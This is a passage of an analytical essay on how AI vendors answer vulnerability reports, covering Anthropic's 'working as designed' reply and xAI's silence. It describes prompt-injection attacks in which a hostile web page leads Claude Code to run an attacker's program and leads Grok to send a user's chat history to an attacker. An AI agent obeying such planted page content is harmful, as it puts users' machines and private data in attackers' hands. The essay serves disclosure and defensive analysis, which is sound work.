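*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports a different kind of reply. Johann Rehberger, who had found the Files API flaw, showed that when a user asked Claude Code for a summary of a hostile web page, the agent could end up running the attacker's program. The attack succeeded as often as four times in five. Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

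Cisco, which had reported a way to persistently manipulate Claude Code's behaviour, describes Anthropic's reasoning in more detail. Anthropic treats the user of the machine as fully trusted and expects users to vet the code repositories they open, so it considers an attack that depends on opening an untrusted repository to be the user's responsibility. Anthropic's bounty rules apply the same principle to a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. If other software then runs the edited files, the user who enabled the mode is responsible.

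This argument has some merit. A coding agent that couldn't run code would be useless, and no vendor can protect people from everything they choose to open. Companies also have to limit what counts as a vulnerability, or every consequence of a powerful tool would qualify. Stating that limit explicitly at least lets cautious customers add their own protections, such as running the agent on a separate machine.

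However, the principle depends on the user having made a choice, such as switching on automatic editing. Rehberger's attack worked in Auto Mode, which Constantin says has been Claude Code's default since mid-August, so many people will be using it without having chosen to. Asking for a summary, as the user did in this attack, also hardly authorises a stranger's program. Anthropic may well have intended the agent to write and run code without asking each time, but it can hardly have intended an attacker to choose the code. A reply that defends how the feature works doesn't address what the attacker can do with it, so GitHub's practice of judging reports by their effect would serve users better here.

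In Cisco's case, Anthropic defended its boundary but also released a change that made the attack considerably less effective. A company can call a behaviour intended and still reduce the harm it does, which is often the most useful outcome for everyone, even if the reporter doesn't change the company's position.

### A report without a visible decision: Grok

Reporters can at least dispute a refusal. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot. If a user asked Grok to summarise a hostile web page, Grok could send the user's chat history to the attacker. Adversa, which sells AI security products, reported the attack to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It published a description the next day but withheld the working attack text.

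The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026) adds, from Adversa's account, that the report went to xAI and HackerOne on 3 June and that Adversa followed up in August. The attack worked in about 40% of some 20 attempts, and there was no patch, CVE or advisory. The site exists to document AI's failings, so it is not neutral, but SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data. These accounts all date from August, and xAI may have fixed the flaw since.

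The 77-day delay, from 3 June to 19 August, was not unusual. OpenAI took just as long to fix ZombieAgent after Bugcrowd had confirmed it, and Project Zero allows 90 days by default. xAI may have been building a general fix or dealing with a more serious problem first, or it may have lost the report. Nobody outside the company could tell which of these had happened, and Adversa decided to publish so that defenders could protect themselves.

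A reply giving the decision, a date and any temporary safeguard would have taken xAI a few minutes. It might not have persuaded Adversa to wait, and Grok's users would still have been at risk, but Adversa would have had something to weigh against publishing. Publication also gave xAI a reason to reconsider how it had ranked the flaw, since anyone could now read how the attack worked. Under SSVC, that changes the flaw's exploitation status from "none" to "public proof of concept", which raises the outcome from "scheduled" to "out-of-cycle" if the company judges the technical impact total.
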